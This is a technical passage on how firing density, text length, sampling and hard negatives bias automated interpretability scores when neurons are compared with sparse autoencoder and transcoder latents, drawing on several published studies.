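In detection, the experimenter decides how many of the texts activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent when they compared ways of writing descriptions. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four of each and reports the harmonic mean of the share of activating texts that fit the description and the share of inactive texts that do not. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses 14 texts per latent, ten random and four that activate it, and reports ordinary accuracy. A scorer that rejects every text would get 10/14, or 0.71, for a rare latent, so these scores are not comparable with balanced accuracies, where the same scorer would get 0.5.

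Because the base rate is fixed, a common and a rare unit get the same score if $h$ and $f$ are the same. But if their descriptions are too broad by the same factor, the rare unit gets a lower $f$. Suppose a description fits every text that activates the unit, but applies to ten times as many texts as it should. If the unit is active in 5% of texts, the description applies to 50% of them. It wrongly fits 47% of the inactive texts, and the balanced accuracy is 0.76. If the unit is active in 0.1% of texts, the description applies to 1% of them. It wrongly fits 0.9% of the inactive texts, and the balanced accuracy is 0.995. In both cases, only one in ten texts that fit the description activates the unit.

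The rare unit's description should produce about one mistake on 100 inactive texts, but on four it will produce none 96% of the time.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of their data. Exposing such errors requires hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how strongly 18 scoring methods respond to descriptions that are too general or too specific. They began with labels that mark the inputs to which a description applies. To make the description too general, they added labels at random until it applied to twice as many inputs. To make it too specific, they removed half of the labels at random. A method passed if the altered labels lowered the score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for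 more than 90% of units in every version of both tests.

The researchers ran the tests on simulated on/off units with perfect original labels and densities from 49.9% down to 0.01%. The table shows how much the score dropped when the label became twice as general.

| Scoring method | Density 10% | Density 1% | Density 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
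| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. The correlations are on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, so a drop of 0.147 means that the ordinary correlation fell from 1 to about 0.71. This matches the formula, which gives 0.71 for a rare unit with a hit rate of 1 and twice as many marked tokens as active ones.

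The results were similar for real units. Across eight settings with vision and language models, the extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of units when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. The extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for 54% of units. Five methods passed, including Pearson correlation on a uniform sample and F1. The researchers think this explains why Huang and colleagues found descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations but rather low F1 scores.

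Random extra labels are artificial errors, since a real over-broad description usually covers related things. The researchers therefore repeated the test on an image classifier, replacing each class with the smallest category that contains it in a standard word hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical, and the same methods passed both times. But balanced accuracy fell for 65% of the units with real categories and for none with random labels, so the random version can overstate how insensitive a method is to over-broad descriptions. Some of the real categories may be much more than twice as large as the class, which would make the error easier to detect.

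In the tests for descriptions that are too specific, by contrast, removing half of the labels lowered balanced accuracy by 0.25 at every density. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a description of a polysemantic unit is too specific if it mentions only one of the unit's meanings. Describing only one of a neuron's two equally common meanings therefore lowers its score by 0.25, while a description that is twice too broad lowers the score of a latent with a density of 0.1% by 0.0005. So detection with random negatives reliably penalizes overly specific descriptions, the error people expect with neurons, but hardly penalizes overly broad ones, the easiest error to make with a rare latent.

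The strongest part of the objection is that an ordinary detection score would be much the same if descriptions of latents were too broad, though this doesn't show that they are.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each method scores the right description higher than wrong ones. They used units whose function they already knew, mostly neurons in the final layer of image classifiers. A perfect method would get 1. Pearson correlation on a uniform sample got 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Rank correlation got 0.09 on a uniform sample and 0.34 with top-and-random sampling. The researchers attribute rank correlation's low scores to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description, because these inputs largely determine the ranking. These failures are also relevant to the automated scores of Bricken and colleagues, though less so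 to their blind human ratings. Neurons in a final layer may behave differently from the hidden units that interpretability researchers usually study.

Ignoring the base rate can also make neurons look better than they are. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using sparse probing, which picks the units whose activity best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. On 1,500 phrases from web text, neurons had a nearly perfect mean AUC of 0.988. The AUC is the probability that a random text with the phrase activates the unit more than a random text without it. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained it for 75.6% of phrases.

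A neuron can have a high AUC for a phrase and still fail the check because the phrases are rare. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in ten million tokens. If the AUC for tokens is 0.988, then on average 1.2% of the other tokens, about 120,000, activate the neuron more strongly than a given occurrence of the phrase. Someone reading the neuron's top texts would see only those other tokens. Because AUC ignores rarity, it hides a real advantage of the latents here.

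### Text length and inactive texts

Detection scores also depend on text length, because a text counts as activating if the unit fires on any of its tokens. If firings are independent, a unit with density $d$ fires at least once in a text of $n$ tokens with probability $1-(1-d)^n$. Paulo and colleagues use texts of 32 tokens, and *Beyond Token Scale* uses 128.

| Density | Activating texts, 32 tokens | Activating texts, 128 tokens |
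|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 10% | 97% | more than 99.999% |

For a latent with a density of 0.1%, almost any random text can serve as a negative example, and the scorer can easily reject most of these texts because they have nothing to do with the latent's subject. For a neuron with a density of 10%, only 3% of 32-token texts are inactive. An experimenter can still find 100 of them in a large corpus, but they are an unusual selection, since each must contain nothing that the neuron responds to. Many of the activating texts may contain only a single weak activation, so the scorer has to distinguish one weak activation from none. With 128-token texts, only about one in 700,000 would be inactive, and a corpus of ten million tokens would probably contain none.

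Bricken's neurons are denser still. They fired on 46% of the tokens in random examples, and at that rate a neuron would stay inactive throughout fewer than one in 300 million 32-token texts. Detection makes no sense for such a neuron until the experimenter decides which activations to treat as zero.

The formula assumes independent firing, but many units fire in bursts. A unit that fires throughout every French text and nowhere else might have a density of 10% and be active in only 10% of texts, so the scorer has plenty of clear negatives. Detection therefore works better for units that track a text's topic than for units that respond to common words, even when both fire equally often.

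The effect can also run the other way if the experimenter doesn't check that random texts are inactive. For example, a test in the proportions of *SAEBench* might use four texts that activate the unit and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long and labelled by whether the unit really fires. If the unit had a density of 10%, nearly all ten random texts would also activate it. The empty description "any text" would then have an accuracy of about 0.98, compared with about 0.31 for a unit with a density of 0.1%. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark counts a token as active only if its activation exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum. This reduces the effect by removing the faintest firings.

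A neuron and a latent can fire at different rates even when they point in nearly the same direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder latents closely copy a single neuron's input and output directions. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B model, these latents typically fired about a third as often as the neurons they copied, on a subset of the same texts. If such a neuron had a density of 3% and its latent 1%, the neuron would fire in 62% of 32-token texts and the latent in 27%. A detection test would give the latent more and easier negatives, although the two units measure almost the same thing.

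### Graded and on/off activity

So far the units have been either on or off, but real activations also vary in strength. When Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier, they do so on the grounds that differences in strength matter little for latents. Whether that is right depends on how much the active values vary. Suppose a unit is on with probability $p$, and that its activations, when it is on, have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $c\mu$. Its total variance is

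$$p(1-p)\mu^2 + p\,c^2\mu^2 ,$$

where the left term comes from switching on and off and the right term from differences in strength. The on/off share of the variance is therefore

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+c^2} .$$

If a scorer predicts exactly when the unit fires, but nothing about how strongly, its correlation is the square root of this share. With $c = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.89 for a density of 0.1%, 0.87 for 20%, 0.82 for 50% and 0.53 for 90%. The correlation therefore changes little below a density of about 20%, and drops substantially only for units that are on most of the time. A neuron whose nonlinear function almost never returns exactly zero has $p$ close to 1, so knowing that it is "on" is almost no help in predicting its activation.

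Even a very rare latent isn't mostly on/off if its strength varies widely. With $c = 1$, the on/off share for a rare unit is only one half, and the best correlation achievable from knowing only whether the unit is on is 0.71. So the claim by Paulo and colleagues depends on the latent's active values staying fairly close to their mean, as well as on sparsity.

A short description usually specifies when a unit fires but gives little idea of how strongly. Such a description can be nearly complete for a rare latent with steady activations, but for a dense neuron it omits most of what the simulation score measures. The dense neuron's lower score is partly fair, because a graded quantity is harder to convey in a sentence. However, a dense neuron can score low even when everything in its description is correct.

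### Evidence that rarer units score higher

Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how scores vary with the shape of a unit's activations. They correlated the top-and-random scores of their residual-stream latents with the mean, variance, skew and kurtosis of the activations. Skew is large when a few values lie far above the rest, and kurtosis is large when extreme values account for much of the variance. The correlations with the score are 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis in the paper's text, but 0.20 and 0.15 in its table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The table also gives −0.09 for the mean and 0.02 for the variance.

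Units that fire more rarely tend to have more skewed activations. For an on/off unit, skew equals $(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1.5 at a density of 20% and about 32 at 0.1%. The positive correlations therefore suggest that rarer latents get somewhat higher scores. The link is weak, because even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in scores. It may be stronger when latents are compared with neurons, because their densities differ more than the densities of latents differ from each other.

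Cunningham and colleagues attribute the link to how networks represent features, not to a bias in the score. They argue that interference from many other directions adds up to roughly bell-shaped noise, so a direction with heavy tails is more likely to correspond to something the network represents. This would also explain why ICA, which looks for such directions, did best among the alternatives they tested. But the correlations would fit equally well if it were simply easier for rarely firing units to score well. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random networks, which is a reason to take this second explanation seriously.

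At a fixed L0, the average latent in a wider dictionary fires less often. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports this shift in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 latents active per token. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.70 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and 0.74 for one with about 131,000, while fuzzing rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The two SAEs have similar L0s, so the average latent in the larger one fires about one-eighth as often. The larger SAE may score higher because its latents have more specific meanings or because random texts are easier to reject for them, and these scores can't show which explanation is right.

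Shabalin and Piotrowski's results make this ambiguity more important for transcoders. The latents that copy neurons fire on average more than ten times as often as the other latents. If detection inflates the scores of rare units, it mainly raises the scores of latents that have no counterpart among the neurons, which are the ones a dictionary is supposed to add.

*Llama Scope* describes latents that fire often as likely to be uninterpretable, and aims for fewer than 2% of the dictionary's latents to have a density above 10%. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this assumption with results from a model that predicts protein structure. In its intruder test, the scorer sees four windows that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out, so guessing is right 20% of the time for every latent. Almost none of the latents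 that fired most often was clearly interpretable. Inactive windows may still be easier to spot for rare latents, and results on proteins may not carry over to text, but this result suggests that the link between rarity and interpretability is not just a product of base rates.

This link spoiled a controlled comparison in the same study. The researchers first compared the most and least stable latents after matching them on firing frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. They traced this to the matching, which had placed both groups in the high-frequency range, where latents were barely interpretable.

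## Matching how often neurons and latents fire

A unit's firing rate affects its score, so a fair comparison has to make neurons and latents about equally sparse or adjust for the difference. An experimenter can set the neurons' weaker activations to zero, compare only units that fire equally often, or sort the scores by firing rate afterwards. The published controls mostly use the first method to lower the neurons' L0, but neurons and latents can still fire at very different rates.

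### Ways to equalise sparsity

Top-k thresholding sets the L0 of a layer of neurons to $k$. Mean density is L0 divided by the number of units. For a layer of $N$ neurons to match the mean density of a dictionary with $M$ latents, $k$ must therefore be the dictionary's L0 scaled by the ratio of the two sizes:

$$k = \text{L0}\cdot\frac{N}{M}.$$

Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP block. To match the density of a dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 43, an experimenter would have to keep about five neurons per token. Keeping 43 would match L0, but the average neuron would fire about nine times as often as the average latent. No number of kept neurons matches both L0 and density unless the dictionary has as many latents as the layer has neurons.

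L0 is the number of descriptions a person must read to account for the activity on one token, so it's the right quantity to match when comparing how much work it takes to explain a token. Density determines how easily a scorer can reject random texts for a single unit, so matching it matters more when the result is an average score per unit.

Top-k thresholding also makes each neuron's activity depend on the other neurons. Suppose $k$ is 1 and a neuron has an activation of 4 on every "degrees" before thresholding. The neuron stays active in a sentence where no other neuron exceeds 3, but thresholding sets it to zero in a sentence where another neuron reaches 6. The description "the word 'degrees'" then gives a wrong prediction for the second sentence, even though the neuron's original activation was the same in both.

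A separate threshold for each neuron avoids this problem. The experimenter sets each threshold so that the neuron exceeds it on a chosen share of tokens, and can even give the neurons the same spread of densities as the latents. The number of active neurons then varies from token to token, but a more serious problem is that the threshold can remove one of a neuron's meanings. For example, a neuron might have activations near 8 on French text and near 5 on closing brackets, each of which makes up 1% of tokens. A threshold that gives the neuron a density of 1% removes the activations on brackets, so "French text" perfectly describes what remains. The rest of the network still receives the activations on brackets, so the score would make the neuron look simpler than it is.

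Pairing compares each latent's score with that of a neuron that fires equally often, without changing any activations. This only works where the firing frequencies of neurons and latents overlap, and the few neurons that fire as rarely as a typical latent may be unusual. Matching on frequency spoiled a comparison in the Boltz-1 study of protein latents for a similar reason.

The experimenter can also keep all the units and sort them into density bins. The adjusted gap is a weighted average of the gaps within the bins,

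$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar S_{\text{latents},b}-\bar S_{\text{neurons},b}\big),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average score in bin $b$ and the weights $w_b$ add up to 1. In an invented example, 90% of latents are rare and score 0.80 on average, while the common ones score 0.60. Only 10% of neurons are rare, and they score 0.75, while the common ones score 0.58. The overall averages are 0.78 for latents and 0.60 for neurons, a gap of 0.18. Within the bins the gaps are only 0.05 and 0.02. The adjusted gap is 0.047 if the weights follow the latents and 0.023 if they follow the neurons. Most of the original gap therefore came from the latents being rarer, although the calculation can't show whether rare units score well because they are clearer or because the test is easier on them.

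### A limit on PCA and ICA directions

Cunningham and colleagues ran an early control of this kind. Because of its learned threshold, a latent is active in a smaller region of the space than a PCA direction, which is active on half of it. To test whether this explained the latents' higher scores, they allowed only $K$ of the PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, setting $K$ for each layer to the average number of active latents in a dictionary with as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. This matched L0, and it also matched mean density if PCA and ICA kept one direction per dimension.

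The limit accounted for at most a small fraction of the latents' lead. This is good evidence that the lead over PCA and ICA was not mainly due to sparsity, but the test did not include neurons. The match may also have been uneven, since activations vary much more along some PCA directions than others. If the rule kept the largest values, most of them would have come from a few high-variance directions, and many other directions would rarely have fired.

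*SAEBench* also has a PCA baseline, but doesn't limit how many components can be active at once, so nearly every component is active on every token. The baseline's scores therefore can't separate the effect of the directions from the effect of sparsity.

### Top-k neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Paulo and colleagues applied top-k thresholding to the neurons of two models and scored them with the same fuzzing and detection tests they used on the latents. The table gives their median scores for Gemma 2 9B. The L0 values are averages over the model's 42 layers, and the densities are calculated from them.

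| Units | Number in the layer | Active per token | Mean density | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, larger dictionary | 131,072 | 43 | 0.03% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Latents, smaller dictionary | 16,384 | 39 or 47 | 0.24% or 0.28% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, top 32 | 14,336 | 32 | 0.22% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, top 256 | 14,336 | 256 | 1.8% | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The smaller dictionary has two possible L0 values because Paulo and colleagues used one dictionary of this size on the residual stream (39) and another on MLP outputs (47), and their results table does not specify which one it describes. With either value, the smaller dictionary is the fair comparison for the top 32 neurons, because the two have similar numbers of units, L0s and mean densities. The dictionary still leads by 0.11 on both tests. The larger dictionary leads by 0.14 on fuzzing and 0.15 on detection, but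 its latents fire only about one-seventh as often as the neurons.

The same table allows a rough estimate of how much sparsity alone contributes. Going from the top 256 neurons to the top 32 makes neurons fire eight times less often and raises the medians by 0.03 and 0.02. Going from the smaller dictionary to the larger one makes latents fire seven to nine times less often and raises the medians by 0.03 and 0.04. At that rate, densities would have to differ by a factor of roughly 300 or more to produce a gap of 0.11. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that mean density explains only a small part of the gap in this experiment.

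The scores of individual units overlap considerably. A quarter of the latents in the smaller dictionary scored 0.59 or less on detection, no better than the median of the top-32 neurons.

The smaller dictionary and the top 32 neurons differ in other ways that could account for some of the 0.11 gap. The Llama results label only the dictionary trained on the MLP, not the one trained on the residual stream. If the Gemma results follow the same convention, the smaller dictionary was trained on the residual stream, so its latents come from a different place than the neurons. In Llama, residual-stream latents scored 0.02 higher than MLP latents on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. If the difference is similar in Gemma, the gap between the neurons and MLP latents from the same block would be about 0.09 on fuzzing and 0.07 on detection. Even then, the MLP latents would come from the block's output,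 while the neurons are in its hidden layer.

Neurons and latents with the same average density can also differ in how their densities are spread. About 10% of the latents in the smaller dictionary fired fewer than 200 times over 10 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the average rate. The top-32 neurons also vary in density, so the medians could come from units with quite different densities.

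The sign of a neuron's activation may matter as well. Both models have gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's large positive and large negative activations occur on nearly unrelated inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe keeping the "most activated" neurons but don't specify whether they ranked them by value or by absolute size. Ranking by value would drop strong negative activations, while ranking by absolute size and scoring each neuron as one unit would mix the texts that activate it positively with those that activate it negatively. Splitting each neuron by sign would have doubled the number of units, so keeping 32 per token would have given a density of 0.11%. Keeping about 68 split units per token would match the density of the residual-stream dictionary.

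The gaps are much larger in Llama 3.1 8B. MLP latents had median scores of 0.79 on both tests, and residual-stream latents scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection. The top 32 neurons scored 0.55 and 0.53, close to the 0.51 that random descriptions get, and the top 256 scored about the same. The neurons and latents don't fire equally often, but the size of the difference is unclear because the results table gives the dictionaries 262,000 latents, an appendix gives them 65,000, and the paper lists no L0 for them. The main text gives a general figure of fewer than 60 active latents per token, although a few of the Gemma dictionaries exceed that. With 60 active latents, the mean density would be about 0.02% for 262,000 latents or 0.09% for 65,000, and the top 32 neurons would fire between two and ten times as often as the latents. That difference is too small to explain a gap of about 0.25,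 judging by the small effect of an eightfold change in Gemma.

### Thresholded neurons scored as if they were a dictionary

A second comparison had a very different result for the same Llama model. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran neurons through *SAEBench* as if they were a dictionary, treating each neuron's activation as a latent's activation and the vector it writes to the block's output as the latent's direction. They scored each layer once with all its neurons and once with only the top 10 on each token. They compared the neurons with SAEs, which reconstruct the block's output, and a transcoder, which predicts that output from the block's input.

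| Model and units | Number in the layer | Active per token | Mean density | Interpretability score | Variance of block output explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents | 16,384 | about 100 | 0.6% | 0.782 | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder latents | 16,384 | 89 | 0.5% | 0.790 | 64% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all neurons | 9,216 | no limit | high | 0.710 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, top 10 neurons | 9,216 | 10 | 0.11% | 0.772 | 16% |
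| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE latents | 32,768 | about 50 | 0.15% | 0.817 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all neurons | 14,336 | no limit | high | 0.751 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 10 neurons | 14,336 | 10 | 0.07% | 0.807 | 24% |

Before thresholding, the SAE latents lead the neurons by 0.072 in Gemma and 0.066 in Llama. Keeping only the top 10 neurons per token, which requires no training, reduces the gap by about 85%, to 0.010 in both models.

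A top-10 neuron fires less than a fifth as often as an SAE latent in Gemma, and less than half as often in Llama. Matching the mean densities would have required keeping about 56 neurons per token in Gemma and 22 in Llama. Ye and colleagues also varied $k$ in Gemma. They describe a larger $k$ as "higher sparsity", but keeping more neurons makes the layer less sparse. They found that a larger $k$ lowers the interpretability score, so at equal densities the latents' lead would probably be larger than 0.010, but still smaller than their 0.072 lead over unthresholded neurons.

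The neurons may fire even less often than the table suggests. The rule in the appendix keeps the 10 neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token, but the benchmark counts only positive activations as firing. Some of the 10 are negative, so fewer than 10 neurons per token count as active. Because only positive activations count, the explainer also receives only those, which avoids mixing the two signs but leaves each neuron's negative activations out of the comparison.

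The remaining gap of 0.010 is close to the noise in the benchmark. Ye and colleagues report margins of about ±0.27 for the interpretability scores and conclude that the methods don't differ substantially. These margins look more like the spread between individual units than the uncertainty of an average. If so, an average over the benchmark's 1,000 units would have a standard error of about 0.004. The paper also includes a "normalised" version of each neuron test that accounts for the length of the vector a neuron writes. According to the appendix, the normalisation comes after the step that produces the activations, so the benchmark should have scored the same activations twice. The two versions' scores differ by at most 0.004, which suggests that a gap of 0.010 in both models is real but very small.

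Ye and colleagues also had one annotator, who did not know where each unit came from, read the 10 most activating texts for 50 randomly chosen units of each kind from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The annotator found a pattern in 14 of the unthresholded neurons, 18 of the top-10 neurons, 15 of the SAE latents and 27 of the transcoder latents. The transcoder's lead came mainly from "superficial" units, which respond to a particular word or to punctuation. With 50 units per group, the difference between 27 and 18 could easily be partly due to chance, and the difference between 15 and 14 is too small to mean anything.

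The same annotator then guessed which kind of unit each was. They recognised 86% of the unthresholded neurons but only 28% of the top-10 neurons, 13% of the SAE latents and 18% of the transcoder latents, where chance would give 25%. Thresholding helped to hide the source. The annotator recognised the neurons by their activations, which were small and varied a lot, rather than by their subject, and the rater in the study by Bricken and colleagues may have done the same.

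The two methods can score similarly and still find different units. In the same layer, only 527 of the 16,384 transcoder latents (3.2%) wrote nearly the same direction as some neuron, while 66% did not closely resemble any neuron. Pairing latents and neurons by direction instead of density would therefore limit the comparison to a small and probably unrepresentative group. The neurons in that group were also easier to interpret. An annotator found a pattern in 23 of 50 neurons with a close match in the transcoder, and in 9 of 50 without one.

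### Why the two studies disagree

In Llama, the gap between latents and top-k neurons is at least 0.24 for Paulo and colleagues and 0.01 for Ye and colleagues. Different scoring scales explain only part of this difference. Only four of the 14 texts in *SAEBench* activate the unit, against half of the texts in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, so missing activating texts lowers a unit's score less on the benchmark. If latents and neurons differ only in the share of activating texts that the scorer finds, a gap of 0.010 on this benchmark corresponds to 0.018 on a balanced test. If only two texts activate the unit, as Ye and colleagues report, it corresponds to 0.035. Both are far below 0.24.

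The choice of activating texts may explain more. Paulo and colleagues draw them evenly from each tenth of a unit's activation range, while the benchmark uses the strongest texts and others sampled with a bias toward strong activations. If neurons have a clear meaning at the top of their range and a mixture of meanings below it, the benchmark will give them higher scores. The two studies also differ in the number of neurons kept, the length of the texts, the treatment of signs and the models that explain and score. Neither study varies these choices one at a time, so it isn't possible to tell which matters most.

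### Sparsity built into the network

Top-k thresholding hides activity that the network still uses. Researchers can instead train a network whose neurons are sparse to begin with. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer models on a collection of children's stories. Each MLP block in their main model has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and a top-k rule inside the block keeps only eight of them active per token. The average neuron is therefore active on about 0.1% of tokens, and the model never uses the activations that the rule removes.

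The researchers scored 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to classify 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per block | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
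| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

The sparse neurons score 0.20 higher than the neurons of a dense model of the same width. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from sparsity, not width. However, the dense models' scores also rise with width, from 0.565 to 0.667.

Part of the 0.20 may still come from the test, because the researchers scored the dense neurons without a threshold, which puts frequently firing neurons at a disadvantage in detection. Applying the top-8 rule to the trained dense model would have separated the effects of training and thresholding, but the paper doesn't include this control. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that thresholding alone can raise scores by about 0.06, though in other models and on another test.

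A second experiment in the paper is less exposed to this problem. The researchers took one sparse block and trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs, with a resulting error of about 8%. They then measured which sparse neurons tended to be active with each dense neuron. On average, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time. The dense block computes nearly the same function, but its neurons respond to several unrelated things. However, it has an eighth as many neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the mixing comes from losing sparsity and how much from losing width.

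The main sparse model would also suit a comparison of neurons with latents, because the researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its layers, each with 8,192 latents and eight active per token. Neurons and latents therefore match in number, L0 and mean density. The paper compares their directions but doesn't score the latents for interpretability. For each neuron, the researchers found the latent with the closest output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Dictionaries can thus miss a network's units even when those units are sparse, though the transcoder came closer than the SAE.

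### Whether sparsity is a confound

A fair test of whether dictionaries find better directions than the neurons should hold everything else equal, including sparsity. Zeroing all but the top 10 neurons doesn't change any neuron's direction, yet it closes most of the gap between raw neurons and latents on *SAEBench*. Most of the latents' lead on that benchmark is therefore not evidence of better directions. Sparsity also gives units an advantage in detection, because a loose description of a rare unit can score almost full marks.

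The argument against matching is that sparsity is how a dictionary makes its latents interpretable. Under the superposition hypothesis, the properties of text that a network represents are mostly rare, so a unit that tracks one of them should fire rarely too. Adjusting for density would then remove the effect being tested, like testing a blood-pressure drug only among patients who end the trial with the same blood pressure. The distillation experiment of Korznikov and colleagues supports this view, since packing a sparse layer into a dense one produced neurons with mixed meanings.

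The disagreement is partly about which comparison answers which question. Someone choosing between reading descriptions of latents and of a model's raw neurons cares about the whole gap, whatever its cause, provided that the test doesn't favour rare units. Someone who claims that the network represents information along the dictionary's directions has to rely on the gap that remains after thresholding the neurons, which is 0.010 for Ye and colleagues and 0.11 in Paulo and colleagues' best-matched Gemma comparison.

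Thresholded neurons also leave out much of what the layer does. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10 neurons explain 16% of the variance in the MLP block's output, while the SAE explains 70% with about 100 latents. The SAE's descriptions thus cover far more of the layer at nearly the same score per unit. Matching the SAE's variance explained would take many more neurons per token, which would lower their scores if the trend Ye and colleagues found with larger $k$ continues.

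The same trade-off exists among dictionaries. *SAEBench* reports that a lower L0 often raises interpretability scores but worsens reconstruction. Because many of its measures depend strongly on sparsity, it recommends training each kind of SAE at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves. If each dictionary is tested at only one L0, the one that scores higher may just be sparser. The same applies when a dictionary beats a layer of neurons at a single $k$.

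## Choosing the texts, the explainer and the scorer

Neurons and latents that fire equally often can still be tested differently. The experimenter chooses which texts the explainer reads, which activating texts the scorer should recognise and which inactive texts it should reject, as well as the language models used as explainer and scorer. Each of these choices can change the average score even if the units stay the same, and some affect neurons more than latents.

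### Texts for the explainer

Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the texts that the explainer reads. Using only a unit's strongest activations often gave short, specific descriptions that fit those texts but missed the rest of the unit's behaviour. Sampling randomly from a wider set gave descriptions that covered more kinds of text but sometimes fit the strongest activations less well. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the activation distribution could produce descriptions too broad to be informative.

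For the invented latent that fires on "degrees", the mix of texts the explainer reads depends on how they are sampled. Four fifths of the latent's activations are strong ones on temperatures, and the rest are weak ones on angles. The 40 strongest texts are all about temperature. A random sample of 40 activating texts includes about eight on angles, and taking four texts from each tenth of the distribution gives exactly eight, because angles make up the weakest fifth. With the equal-width intervals that Bricken and colleagues used, all the activations fall into two intervals, one for temperatures and one for angles, so taking equal numbers from each would make half the texts about angles.

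For a latent with one meaning, all these samples lead to much the same description. The texts that activate a polysemantic neuron most strongly may give a clear but narrow description. A wider sample gives the explainer several unrelated groups of texts, which it has to list or cover with a vague phrase.

### Activating texts for the scorer

A narrow description loses points only if the scoring texts include activations that it misses. Suppose that the scorer correctly rejects every inactive text, and that the description fits a share $c$ of the activating texts in the sample. The balanced accuracy is then

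$$B = \frac{1+c}{2}.$$

The table applies this to the invented latent and to an invented neuron. Of the texts that activate the neuron, the strongest tenth are French and the rest contain closing brackets. In both cases, the explainer has seen only the strongest texts.

| Unit | Description | Score on the strongest texts | Score on texts from every tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | "degrees" in statements of temperature | 1.00 | 0.90 |
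| Neuron | French text | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With the same units and descriptions, the latent leads by 0.35 in one test and not at all in the other. The tests measure two different things, whether the strongest activations have a describable meaning and whether that description covers everything that activates the unit.

Paulo and colleagues found a large gap between latents and top-k neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, while Ye and colleagues found almost none. Only Ye and colleagues used a benchmark that favours strong activations, which could explain part of the disagreement.

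Scoring on random text avoids favouring strong activations. Paulo and colleagues say that the usual oversampling of top-activating texts reduces variance with little compute but introduces bias. When Cunningham and colleagues scored on random text only, the latents kept their lead, though scores were much lower.

This makes it unlikely that the latents' lead came only from their strongest activations. The explainer had still read only top-activating texts, so the random fragments tested whether its descriptions also held for weaker activations. But the check did not include MLP neurons.

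### Hard negatives

A scorer can reject most random texts even with a vague description of a rare latent. Detecting vague descriptions requires hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. For a latent that fires on "degrees" after a number, these could be sentences about university degrees.

There are two simple ways to find texts that resemble a unit's activating examples but leave it inactive. One is to take the tokens on which the unit fires most strongly and look for other texts that contain them but don't activate the unit. These texts test whether the description specifies the right context. The other is to take texts that activate similar latents, for example those with nearby directions in the dictionary, but not the latent being tested. These test whether the description separates two related meanings, such as temperatures in weather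 reports and oven temperatures in recipes.

The score then depends on how many hard negatives the experimenter includes. Let $s$ be their share of the inactive texts, $f_h$ the scorer's false-alarm rate on them, $f_r$ its false-alarm rate on random texts and $h$ its hit rate. Balanced accuracy is

$$B = \frac{1 + h - s f_h - (1-s) f_r}{2}.$$

With the description "the word 'degrees'", $h$ and $f_h$ are 1 and $f_r$ is close to 0. The score is 1.00 if all the negatives are random, 0.75 if half are hard, and 0.50 if all are hard. Scores from tests with different shares of hard negatives are therefore not comparable, and a low score on hard negatives alone exaggerates how often the description would fail in ordinary text.

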